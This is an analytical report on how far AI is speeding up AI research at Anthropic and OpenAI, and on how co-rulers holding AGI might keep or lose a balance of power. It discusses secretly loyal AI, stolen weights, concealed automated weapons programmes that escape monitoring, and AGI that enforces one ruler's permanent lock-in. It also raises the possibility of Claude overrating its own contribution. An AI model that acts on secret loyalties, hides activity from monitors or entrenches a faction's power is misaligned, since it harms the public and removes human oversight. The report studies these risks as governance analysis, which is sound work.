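Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

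The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If they are right, a rival would get most of that speed-up only when its own AI became as good, which is how a one-month lead could turn into a larger ratio.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

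Anthropic has also published figures on its own research work, which it rates on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None had reached AL5.

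Claude produced these ratings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels. The rise is so large that it probably reflects a real change, but the figure would be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution.

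The staff's estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. People also find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken them without help.

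There is less evidence about OpenAI. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure is also self-reported, and it measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much faster its research goes. By March 2028 the company hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. If both companies are speeding up in the same way, neither will necessarily pull away from the other.

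Faster coding may simply move the delay elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became Anthropic's bottleneck. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would go at most five times as fast. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic withheld evidence on this point, so readers can't examine it.

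### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when better AI would speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating on its own, with no additional researchers or chips. They distinguish three outcomes. If an improvement of 1% in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by less than 1%, growth fades. If it raises the rate by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it raises it by more than 1%, growth accelerates. (The formula *k*/(*T* − *t*) describes the case where the rate rises by 2%.)

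Their test multiplies three numbers:

- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks
- how strongly better algorithms raise that score, which they put at about 6.5

Progress sustains itself if the product is more than 1. Given the other two estimates, that would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

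Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and his co-authors make a rough calculation. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point. That makes the product a little under 0.6. Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, so the true product may be lower.

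Feedback this weak would not make progress self-sustaining, but it could still widen a lead between rulers whose investment grew at slightly different rates. In the model, a feedback strength of *f* multiplies the effect of any difference in the growth of other research inputs by 1/(1 − *f*), which is about 2.3 when *f* is 0.56. If one ruler expanded his research staff and experimental computing 1 percentage point a year faster than another, his algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 points a year faster. With *f* at 0.9, they would improve 10 points a year faster.

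The same formula helps interpret METR's result. Feedback with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress and then leave it there, so a doubled pace does not show that progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model, in which progress can likewise be fast without amplifying itself. It adds that amplification can begin before anyone can see progress accelerating, so co-rulers might get no clear warning.

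The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from helping a little to helping a great deal, so the latest figure is probably higher. Taken literally, the staff's more recent reports imply that their productivity doubled from one model to the next. That would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model was less than about five points better. But self-reports are weak evidence, and research does not speed up in proportion to staff productivity, because it also needs computing power.

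Past trends look more like exponential growth than hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at some date *T*. The research organisation Epoch AI tested how well several curves predicted later results on four measures of AI capability. Progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step. On those three, a pair of straight lines predicted better than the other curves, including a hyperbolic one. Two of the measures, the capabilities index and the logarithm of the length of tasks AI can do, rise in a straight line when the underlying ability grows exponentially, so the growth rate seems to have jumped once. But a hyperbolic curve of the form *k*/(*T* − *t*) would also look much like exponential growth until fairly close to *T*.

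Even self-sustaining progress might stop early. Suppose an AI system needs two processes that each use half of its computing power. If AI researchers cut one process's computing needs to zero but could not improve the other, the system would become only twice as efficient. A ruler whose AI was good at improving the easier process would gain a lead and then slow down, giving the others time to catch up. The progress might also be narrow. Cunningham and his co-authors think acceleration is more likely in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A large lead in those fields would help with hacking but might help much less in a war or a negotiation.

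None of these obstacles is certain to hold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, even a small gap in technical skill could then become a large gap in power.

### Whether near-equal rulers could stay near-equal

Arguably, several people with near-equal AGI would not stay near-equal for long. AGI could keep inventing new weapons and better AI, so a defence that worked one month might fail the next, and rulers would never have time to learn what deters one another. Whoever was slightly ahead would have a strong reason to sabotage the others before they caught up, and his AI might advise him to do so. The main exception would be the United States and China, which might develop AGI side by side because each could answer sabotage with nuclear weapons, although that balance might not last.

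In this exception, the United States and China could stay in balance because neither could disable the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, not because their AI systems were equally good. A lead in AI is therefore most dangerous when it lets the leader attack without suffering serious retaliation.

The argument also assumes that followers can't catch up quickly, but so far they mostly have. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 rating points of one another in the Arena, an online contest in which people compare answers from different models. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point gap means that people would prefer the leader's answer only about 53% of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek was 79 points behind the leader, which corresponds to about 61%.

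Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have found it somewhat harder to catch up. The best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Public rankings may not show a company's full lead. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that companies keep stronger models for internal use, and METR's estimate for Anthropic included several unreleased models. People who vote on ordinary answers may also miss a difference that would matter in designing a weapon.

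Even partial diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to everyone else, can keep a group together. Suppose the strongest of the rulers with powers 3, 4 and 5 gains 5% a month, but each month the others undo a fixed fraction *k* of the advantage he has built up, measured as a logarithm. That advantage then levels off at 0.05/*k*.

| Share of the gained advantage that the others undo each month | Where the strongest ruler's power levels off | Result |
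|---|---|---|
| None | It keeps growing | He passes 7 after about seven months |
| 10% | 8.2 | He passes 7 after about eleven months |
| 15% | Just under 7 | The three stay in balance |
| 20% | 6.4 | The three stay in balance |

A difference between 10% and 15% is enough to decide whether he rules alone, which is also why secrecy matters so much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company withheld details from METR's report partly because they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He evidently thinks rivals could use the information, though the company also has commercial reasons for secrecy.

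AI methods might spread more slowly just when their spread was most needed to keep one ruler from pulling ahead. Methods spread partly because researchers change jobs, talk to friends and publish papers. A ruler who had replaced his researchers with loyal AI would have almost nobody who could pass his methods on.

Theft could close a gap much faster. An AI system is a set of files, called weights, and a thief who copies them gets the whole system at once. Forethought expects countries outside a leading AI project to consider stealing its weights, or even bombing it, if they thought the project might come to rule the world. At 5% growth a month, the weaker rulers in the example would need to steal the strongest ruler's latest system at least every seven months to stop him from passing 7. They would also need enough chips to run it, and it might be secretly loyal to the ruler they stole it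 from.

Chips might limit a lead more reliably than either of these, at least for a few years. Cunningham and his co-authors discuss evidence that many better algorithms have helped mainly when developers trained very large systems. In an extreme version, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of computing used in training. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms don't increase capability without more chips. If this were true, a ruler with brilliant AI researchers but no new chips would soon stop pulling ahead.

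A supplier that served all the rulers could therefore keep their AI close in capability by selling each of them the same number of chips. Selling to the highest bidder would widen the leader's advantage, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. A ruler who seized the factory would have both the lead and the means to extend it. Developers may have favoured algorithms that suit large systems because they expected to have more chips every year. A ruler who was short of chips, though, would direct his AI to look for algorithms that suit smaller systems.

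### Why companies are a poor guide to rulers with armies

Several AI companies have stayed close to one another for years, but a government protects each of them from the others. OpenAI cannot send soldiers to seize Anthropic's data centres, and if it hacked into them, Anthropic could go to the police. The company in front has to win customers, and one that falls behind may lose some sales but can raise more money and try again next year. Co-rulers would have no such protection, so one who fell behind could be killed.

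Companies also reveal much of what they know by selling access to their models, since rivals can use and study a new model the day it goes on sale. Investors will fund a company that has fallen behind if they think it will recover. A ruler, though, would have no reason to sell his best system to a colleague he feared, and he could forbid his staff to work for anyone else.

Both of these differences suggest that an AI lead would grow more easily between co-rulers than it has between companies. But rulers have territory, soldiers and weapons that remain useful even if somebody else's AI is better. Most customers might switch to a company whose AI was twice as good as its rival's, but a ruler with the same advantage might still be unwilling to attack a colleague who has nuclear missiles.

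A company would also find it harder to turn even a very large lead into political power. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to become a de facto world government, because the company's government starts with far more military power and can monitor the company and take it over by force. An executive who shared power with a president would be in a similar position until he had forces of his own. The president's best time to act against him would be before then, even if the executive's AI was already far ahead.

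## What could make AI-era power-sharing last longer

Better monitoring and stronger defences might keep co-rulers together for longer. A president who shared power with the head of an AI company, for example, would have less reason to strike early if he could see what the company was doing with its AI and expected to survive an attack. Great wealth might also help, because co-rulers would gain less by robbing one another. An AI that took orders from them only when they agreed might help too. But all of these can fail, and better monitoring and defences can even make a purge easier.

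### Monitoring one another

In Svolik's model, a leader gains power over his allies because they see only part of what he does, and AI could show them more. Stalin's colleagues did not keep track of whom he appointed, but an AI system could have read every appointee's file in an afternoon.

Suppose a leader with half of the regime's power can secretly raise his share to 0.78, as in the earlier example. If his allies notice in time, they rebel, and if they win, he loses everything. Let *d* be the chance that they notice and *p* the chance that their rebellion succeeds. His expected share after the grab is 0.78 × (1 − *dp*), which is less than the 0.5 he already has if *dp* is above about 0.36. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, monitoring deters him when it catches at least 72% of such grabs. If a rebellion has only a 30% chance, the grab raises his expected share even if his allies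 are certain to notice. Boix and Svolik similarly found that a council makes a leader's breaches visible but restrains him only while his allies could still overthrow him. Co-rulers would therefore need to set up monitoring before any of them had a loyal AI army.

They would also need alarms they could believe. Suppose a ruler plots against his colleagues in one year out of 20, and the monitoring system catches 95% of plots but raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that he is guilty is only 50%, which is too low for the allies in the earlier example, who had to be about 78% sure before rebelling made sense. If the system raised false alarms in only 1% of the years without a plot, an alarm would mean an 83% chance of guilt, which is high enough for them to act.

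Monitoring would matter most if a ruler could win by preparing in secret. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the spread of AGI would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. The players would face it only once, because the first to attack would probably win by hiding while his AI rapidly improved itself and its weapons. He could not hide for long if the other rulers could see what his computers were doing.

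But an AI programme may be harder to detect than the secret programmes of the past. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments badly underestimated the programme until defectors described it. AI systems doing the research would not defect, and a largely automated programme would leave fewer of the traces that spies look for, such as specialists moving to a remote town. As algorithms improved, a ruler could also do more each year with the same hidden chips. Co-rulers could monitor one another most easily if nearly all of their chips were in a few known places.

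The greater danger is that whoever runs the monitoring could use it to purge the others. Beria had this kind of power over his colleagues through his archives, and To Lam had it through his investigators. A co-ruler who ran an AI monitoring system could read his colleagues' messages, choose which of their offences to reveal and leave his own out of the record. If he also had the best AI, he might forge evidence that they could not disprove.

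Co-rulers could reduce this danger by having an AI inspector that answered only questions they had agreed on in advance. For example, it might report whether a data centre had trained an unapproved system and reveal nothing else. This would leave less information that could be used in a purge, but the rulers would still have to trust whoever built the inspector.

Sharing information about weapons can strengthen or weaken power-sharing. A ruler who knows how strong his colleagues are is less likely to join a purge that would leave him as the next victim. But a detailed inventory of a colleague's defences also shows an attacker where that colleague is vulnerable.

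### Stronger defences

The earlier coalition examples used an elimination threshold of 50%, so attackers needed a majority of the group's power. A higher threshold can represent stronger defences, though that interpretation is this report's and not part of Acemoglu and colleagues' model. At 60%, attackers need more than one and a half times the power of the people they attack, and at 75%, more than three times.

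Stronger defences can lead to the expulsion of a ruler who would have been safe under weaker ones. Suppose three rulers have powers 3, 4 and 5, and attackers need more than half of the total power to expel someone. All three stay, because if any two expelled the third, the stronger of them could then expel the other. If the threshold rises to 60%, attackers need more than 7.2, and rulers 4 and 5 have 9 between them. Once those two are alone, ruler 5 would need more than 5.4 to expel ruler 4, but has only 5. Ruler 4 can therefore safely join ruler 5 in expelling ruler 3.

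Applying the same procedure to other thresholds gives an erratic pattern:

| Threshold | Attackers need more than | Pairs that could expel the third ruler | Of these, pairs that could last | Final ruling group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 3 and 4; 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | None | 3, 4, 5 |
| 58% | 6.96 | 3 and 4; 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | 3 and 4; 4 and 5 | 3, 4 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4, 5 |
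| 65% | 7.8 | 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | 3 and 5; 4 and 5 | 3, 5 |
| 70% | 8.4 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4, 5 |
| 75% | 9 | None | None | 3, 4, 5 |

(Where two pairs could last, the one with less total power forms.)

All three rulers are safe when their defences are below about 56% or at least 75%. Between those levels, two of them could safely turn on the third, and any of the three can be the victim, depending on how strong the defences are. If rulers improved their defences gradually, they would pass through this range.

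Above that range, strong defences also make the group less fragile. With a majority threshold, a lasting group provably always stops being stable when a member dies, but this is no longer true at 75%. If any one of the three died, neither survivor would have more than 75% of their combined power, so the remaining pair could last too.

Strong defences would also give the others more time to respond to a growing lead. If ruler 5 gains 5% a month on his colleagues, he can expel both of them after about seven months under a majority threshold. With an 80% threshold, he and ruler 4 could expel ruler 3 after about ten months, but about 14 months later he could expel ruler 4 too. If ruler 4 refused to join him, he would need about 35 months from the start to expel both. Joining him would initially raise ruler 4's share only from about 27% to 33%, so ruler 4 would do better to protect ruler 3 unless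 he was very impatient.

Nobody knows whether AI will help defenders or attackers more. An AI could find and fix weaknesses in its owner's computers before a rival's AI exploited them. But a defender has to prepare for every kind of attack, including attacks with weapons nobody has invented yet, and can't be sure the defences work until someone attacks.

Strong defences have another drawback. Co-rulers rely on being able to remove a colleague who cheats, and strong defences make that harder. In the monitoring example, a leader whom his allies had only a 30% chance of overthrowing could ignore them even when they saw everything he did. Strong defences therefore suit rulers who each hold something of their own, such as an army or a territory. They are less help to rulers who share a treasury and a civil service, because a leader could gradually take these over while his defences protected him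 from removal.

### Long horizons and plenty

If AI made the rulers extremely rich, they would have less reason to fight over wealth. Ruler 5 has five-twelfths of the resources and would have 2.4 times as much if he expelled both colleagues. If he valued every extra dollar equally, he should attack whenever his chance of winning was above 42%.

But most people care less about an extra dollar when they are already rich. Suppose instead that each doubling of his wealth is worth the same to him, and that a failed attack would leave him with barely enough to live on. If his present share is a thousand times that amount, he should attack only if his chance of winning is above about 89%. If it is a million times that amount, the threshold rises to 94%. Greater wealth would therefore make him more cautious, but he might still attack if his AI estimated his chance of winning at 99%.

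The prospect of a very long life could make rulers either more or less willing to share power. In Boix and Svolik's model, patient rulers are more likely to keep the bargain because cheating today costs them income later, but only if somebody is left to punish them. If a ruler could remove his colleagues for good, patience might make him more willing to attack. Suppose ruler 5 values every dollar equally again, and an attack would cost him a year's income. He needs about a 60% chance of winning if he values next year's income at 70% of this year's, but only about 42% if he values it at 99%, because one lost year hardly matters to someone who expects to rule for centuries.

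A long horizon also leaves more time for accidents. If an arrangement had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

Two people cannot both hold the highest rank, however wealthy they are. The Soviet leaders quarrelled over policy, prestige and old grudges more than over money, and a ruler who had everything else might care even more about his standing. Some decisions also cannot be split. If one ruler wanted to restore elections and another did not, sharing a larger budget would not settle their disagreement.

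### An AI that obeys only joint instructions

Co-rulers might also agree to share one AI that acted only on instructions they had all approved. Each ruler could then veto its use against them. AI 2027's Oversight Committee comes close to this, since the full committee must approve changes to the AI's goals.

Someone might think a secure sole ruler would be less dangerous than several armed rivals, because competition for power makes people behave worse, while people who feel safe can be more generous. That person could still prefer a small cooperative group with one AI to one-person rule. The group's members could feel almost as safe as a sole ruler. If none of them could gain by plotting, and the AI followed something like an average of what they all wanted, one cruel member could not decide everything.

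Suppose that 5% of the people who might seize power are cruel, meaning that they would enjoy making others suffer. A sole ruler would then have a 5% chance of being cruel. In a group of three chosen at random, the chance that at least two are cruel is about 0.7%, and the chance that all three are is about 0.01%. Real plotters choose one another, so these group figures would probably be higher. If each member still had a 5% chance of being cruel, the chance that all three were cruel could be at most 5%. The chance that at least two were cruel could reach 7.5% if cruel members always came in pairs.

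This argument depends on nobody being able to use the AI in a power struggle. The rulers would have to trust training they could not carry out themselves, and rule out the possibility that the AI was secretly loyal to one of them or to an engineer. None of them could have a private way to control it, such as a spare copy of the system, an administrator's password or troops who could take the data centre. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can govern rulers.

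Even a system that worked perfectly would need a rule for what to do when the rulers disagreed. If it stopped until they agreed, any of them could demand concessions by refusing to approve something essential, such as the next food delivery. If it carried on with its last instructions, any ruler who preferred those instructions could block every change. The rulers might avoid the worst of this by listing routine tasks that no one could interrupt, but they would need to agree on what to include.

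The rulers would also have to decide who could change the rule itself. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) examines groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule. Under its assumptions, which include members who judge a new rule pessimistically, only three kinds of rule preserve themselves:

- One person decides everything.
- Any two of three particular people can decide.
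- One particular person decides but needs the agreement of at least one of several partners.

The list does not include a rule that all three co-rulers must agree, but real rulers might keep such a rule because each would know that his veto protected him from the others. If urgent decisions kept stalling, though, they might agree to let any two of them give the AI instructions, and two could then order it to remove the third. They could still require unanimity for any order that threatened a member, but it might be unclear whether moving a member's guards to another city counted as a threat.

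### Proposals for sharing control of AGI

Recent proposals for sharing control of AGI mostly concern countries rather than individual rulers, but they face the same enforcement problem. *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that limits on power must be self-enforcing, meaning that the people they bind have reasons to comply after the bargain is made. It draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of England. Before 1688, the Crown often changed or broke the terms of its loans. After the revolution of 1688–89, it needed Parliament's consent for major changes to taxes and loans. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who cheated, and it was committed to funding the state if he kept his word. An AI-era ruler with his own automated income and army would not need such funding or consent.

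Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) models AGI governance on Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up to own a satellite network. Forethought considers Intelsat a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a plan, which Forethought describes as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its details. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train the most advanced AI outside it.

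The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block such a decision, and the United States could block one on its own. (The attached draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' agreement. Under that version, the United States could win a major vote with newer members' support even if most founders objected.)

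If these votes were power in the coalition model, the member with 52% could expel the rest under a majority threshold. Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards against a takeover by the United States. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the AI's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require at least two-thirds of the founders.

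Cryptographers know how to divide a secret in this way. In the simplest case, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. Requiring more than two holders takes a more complicated curve. This protects stored files well, but a working AI has to use its weights, and whoever controls the computer running it might be able to copy them. The switches would not stop a copy running somewhere else. Both safeguards assume that the founders would discover a betrayal before it was complete.

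The plan also relies on trade. Countries that broke the limits on training would lose access to AI products, and those that complied would receive a share of the profits. Before AGI existed, the smaller founders might persuade the United States to join by threatening to withhold chips or the machines that make them. That threat would be much weaker after AGI if the United States already had enough chips and its AI could design substitutes.

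Deterrence could help preserve power-sharing in ways that votes cannot. Under a scheme known as mutual assured AI malfunction, countries would leave their AI projects open to sabotage so that rivals could stop any one of them from bidding for dominance. Co-rulers could do the same by keeping their data centres within reach of one another's weapons while protecting themselves and their armies. A ruler who saw a colleague pulling ahead could then wreck the colleague's computers without trying to kill him. This would work only if rulers could tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research and if nobody secretly moved his AI to a safer place. Even if their AI were equally good, one ruler might pull ahead of the others by using his more aggressively to build factories and robots.

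Another difficulty is that votes can stay fixed while real power changes. In its note on world government, Forethought favours fixed voting shares because AI might allow very rapid population growth. If votes depended on population, a country could seize control by multiplying its citizens or creating digital ones. But Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become badly out of proportion. Among co-rulers, one whose army had grown tenfold would have the most reason to ignore a vote in which he still had only an equal share.

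Forethought proposes settling the permanent arrangements later, within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. That would avoid fixing a constitution before anyone understands what AGI can do, and the members could use AI to help design a better one. But this plan depends on the members still being able to make one another negotiate in good faith. If one member had become far more powerful than the others by then, it could refuse to sign anything that reduced its power.

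## What follows once one ruler is left

Personal rule, in which one ruler can refuse any limit on his power, has often been temporary. When Stalin died in March 1953, his colleagues went back to dividing the top posts among themselves. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and within a month a group of senior leaders arrested his widow and three of her allies, who had hoped to carry on his policies. Deng Xiaoping later became the dominant leader, but he had to bargain with other veterans of the revolution. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) classes the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao as relatively institutionalised dictatorships, in which a party or another body limits the leader.

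Stalin and Mao both died of natural causes, and both left colleagues with enough power to form a new ruling group. AI might change either condition.

### What happens when a dictator dies

A dictator's death usually changes less than people expect. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that it seldom leads to a new regime, unlike most other changes of leader. Their Good Authority article *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016) gives the main results, which cover all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

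| | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Same regime a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Same regime five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year he left | 6% | 32% |
| New dictatorship, where the regime fell | 70% | 54% |

About ten of the 79 regimes therefore fell within a year, and only about three of those gave way to democracy.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by saying that a dead leader's supporters could lose their positions if they fought over who should replace him. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave his powers to the chairman of the Senate. The prime minister took them instead, and two months later the political system was still intact. But part of the difference in the table arises because a coup or a mass protest, unlike a heart attack, is a sign that many people already want a change.

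These figures do not measure how often a ruler's death brings back collective rule. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a regime as surviving if the same group stays in power under the same rules. By that definition, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death, even though a committee replaced him. In highly personalised dictatorships, where no strong party or army could organise the succession, 22% of regimes collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of institutionalised ones. We don't know how many of the other 78% went on under a single ruler.

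Power may become less concentrated after the ruler dies. Most dictators avoid naming a successor because an heir could gather supporters and push the dictator out early. The next leader may therefore start with few allies in key posts, while his colleagues already have theirs. He can still go on to rule alone. A dictator can also spare his successor this weak start by preparing his son for the job, as North Korea's first two leaders did.

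Waiting for a ruler to die can take a long time. Dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven years for those who left in other ways. According to Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), an interview about Vladimir Putin and other long-serving leaders, a personalist ruler is vulnerable to a coup in his early years, but after about 20 years he is most likely to leave by dying.

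### Two yearly risks

How much time a country spends under collective rule depends on how often it collapses and how often it comes back. Let *h* be the chance that collective rule collapses into personal rule in a given year, and *r* the chance that it returns in a given year of personal rule. Over a long period, collapses and returns have to balance. If *s* is the share of years under collective rule, then *s* × *h* = (1 − *s*) × *r*, which gives

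*s* = *r*/(*h* + *r*)

If the yearly chance of collapse into rule by one person (*h*) and the yearly chance of returning to collective rule (*r*) are both 5%, the country spends half its time under collective rule, in spells that last 20 years on average. If *r* is zero, the first collapse is permanent, so the long-run share is zero however small *h* is.

Soviet history gives rough values for these numbers. The three spells of collective leadership lasted about 23 years in total, if we count Brezhnev's removal of Podgorny in 1977 as the end of the third, so *h* is about 13% a year. Stalin and Khrushchev then dominated for about 31 years between them, and collective leadership returned both times, so *r* is about 6.5% a year and the long-run share of time under collective leadership is about a third. But Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, so perhaps he never ruled alone. If his years count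 as collective, the share rises to about 39%. Both estimates rest on a handful of changes in one country.

The table shows how the chances work out over 50 years.

| *h* | *r* | Long-run share of collective rule | Chance of collective rule in 50 years, if several rule now | Chance of collective rule in 50 years, if one rules now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 9% | 14% | 9% |
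| 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 61% | 0 |

Cutting both chances from 5% to 0.5% leaves the long-run share at a half but makes the starting point matter much more. After 50 years, a country that began with several rulers is then four times as likely to have collective rule as one that began with a single ruler, whereas at 5% the starting point makes almost no difference. If AI made every arrangement more durable, it might therefore mainly preserve whatever existed when it arrived.

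Nobody knows what *h* would be for a group that ruled through AI, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than the average *h* would suggest. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The group then has a 31% chance of lasting 50 years without a collapse, compared with 8% if *h* were known to be 5%, the average. This is higher because the group has a good chance of lasting if *h* is 1%.

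The real chances also change over time. Returns cluster around a ruler's death, and a leader who has just taken over is easier to remove than one who has spent ten years promoting loyalists. The model leaves out other endings, such as the elections that replaced the juntas of Chile and Argentina.

### How AI could close the way back

The simplest way for *r* to fall would be for rulers to live longer. Suppose collective rule can return only when a ruler dies, and that half of all deaths bring it back. If rulers hold power for an average of 16 years before dying, *r* is about 3% a year, and with *h* at 5% the long-run share of collective rule is 38%. If they held power for 160 years, *r* would be about 0.3% and the share would fall to 6%.

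Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes death as a natural limit on how long values and power structures last, and gives two ways advanced AI could remove that limit. It might speed up research on ageing until people stopped dying of old age, or it might let a ruler live on as a digital copy. Forethought imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Forethought thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

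A Politburo of Stalins is a less convincing example than it looks, because its members would know exactly how Stalin treated his colleagues. If each copy wanted power for itself, the copies would have the same trouble trusting each other as any other co-rulers. The regime would be stable only if the copies all wanted the original to rule, or cared more about a shared goal than about their own positions.

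A ruler who accepted that he would die could use AI to choose his successor safely. His forces could refuse to obey the heir until they had confirmed the ruler's death, so naming an heir would no longer give a rival a chance to build up support. The heir might still be tempted to hasten his death, so the ruler might keep the name secret. Either way, the forces would obey the heir as soon as they confirmed the death, and the ruler's former colleagues would have nothing to bargain with. According to Forethought, rulers might even be able to choose the preferences of the next generation, whether human or digital.

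AI might also go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after he had gone. The fullest argument for this comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought summarises. Suppose whoever dominates the world wants to preserve a constitution forever. They could:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal
2. make every police and military AI obey the constitution and consult this AGI when its meaning is in dispute
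3. store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack could destroy them all
4. reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions have kept their goals.

Courts today have to guess what the people who wrote an old constitution would have thought about a new case. With this method, a court could instead put the question to a perfect record of the constitution's first guardian. The constitution could be as short as a decree that one family should always rule.

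Finnveden and his co-authors say a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if it could have turned out in many ways before then, but only a few of them remain likely afterwards. This definition doesn't require change to be impossible. A sole ruler could be free to restore collective rule at any time and never choose to. In the two-number model, *r* would then be just the chance that he changed his mind.

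New inventions, leaders' mistakes and foreign enemies have also upset settled regimes in the past. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that all of these could become rarer. Better forecasts from AI would help leaders avoid mistakes, and inventions would stop coming once people had discovered nearly everything. Foreign enemies would matter less if one power dominated the world or if defence became much easier than attack. A reader objects that several immortal rulers with conflicting values might go on fighting, in which case natural selection would decide the outcome and nothing would be settled in advance. This objection would fail if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, but nobody knows whether that will happen.

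The enforcement scheme also has weak points. Reloading the original AGI would not help if it had misunderstood the constitution from the start, and the AGI would eventually have to judge cases its makers had never imagined. Whoever guarded the stored copies might replace them. The scheme also requires giving an AGI a precise goal and checking that it has that goal, which nobody can yet do reliably.

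### How the same tools could protect co-rulers

An AI that could enforce one ruler's decree could also enforce an agreement among several people. Forethought thinks two countries could sign a treaty that AGI would enforce indefinitely, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty. Co-rulers with their own forces could do the same. Their promises would then be binding, which might bring *h* close to zero.

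A co-ruler might also protect himself without anyone else's agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could let people make irrevocable commitments to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt them too. The weakest of three rulers could order his AI to wreck the country's chip factories if the others ever expelled him. The others would then gain much less by expelling him, though a false alarm could ruin all three.

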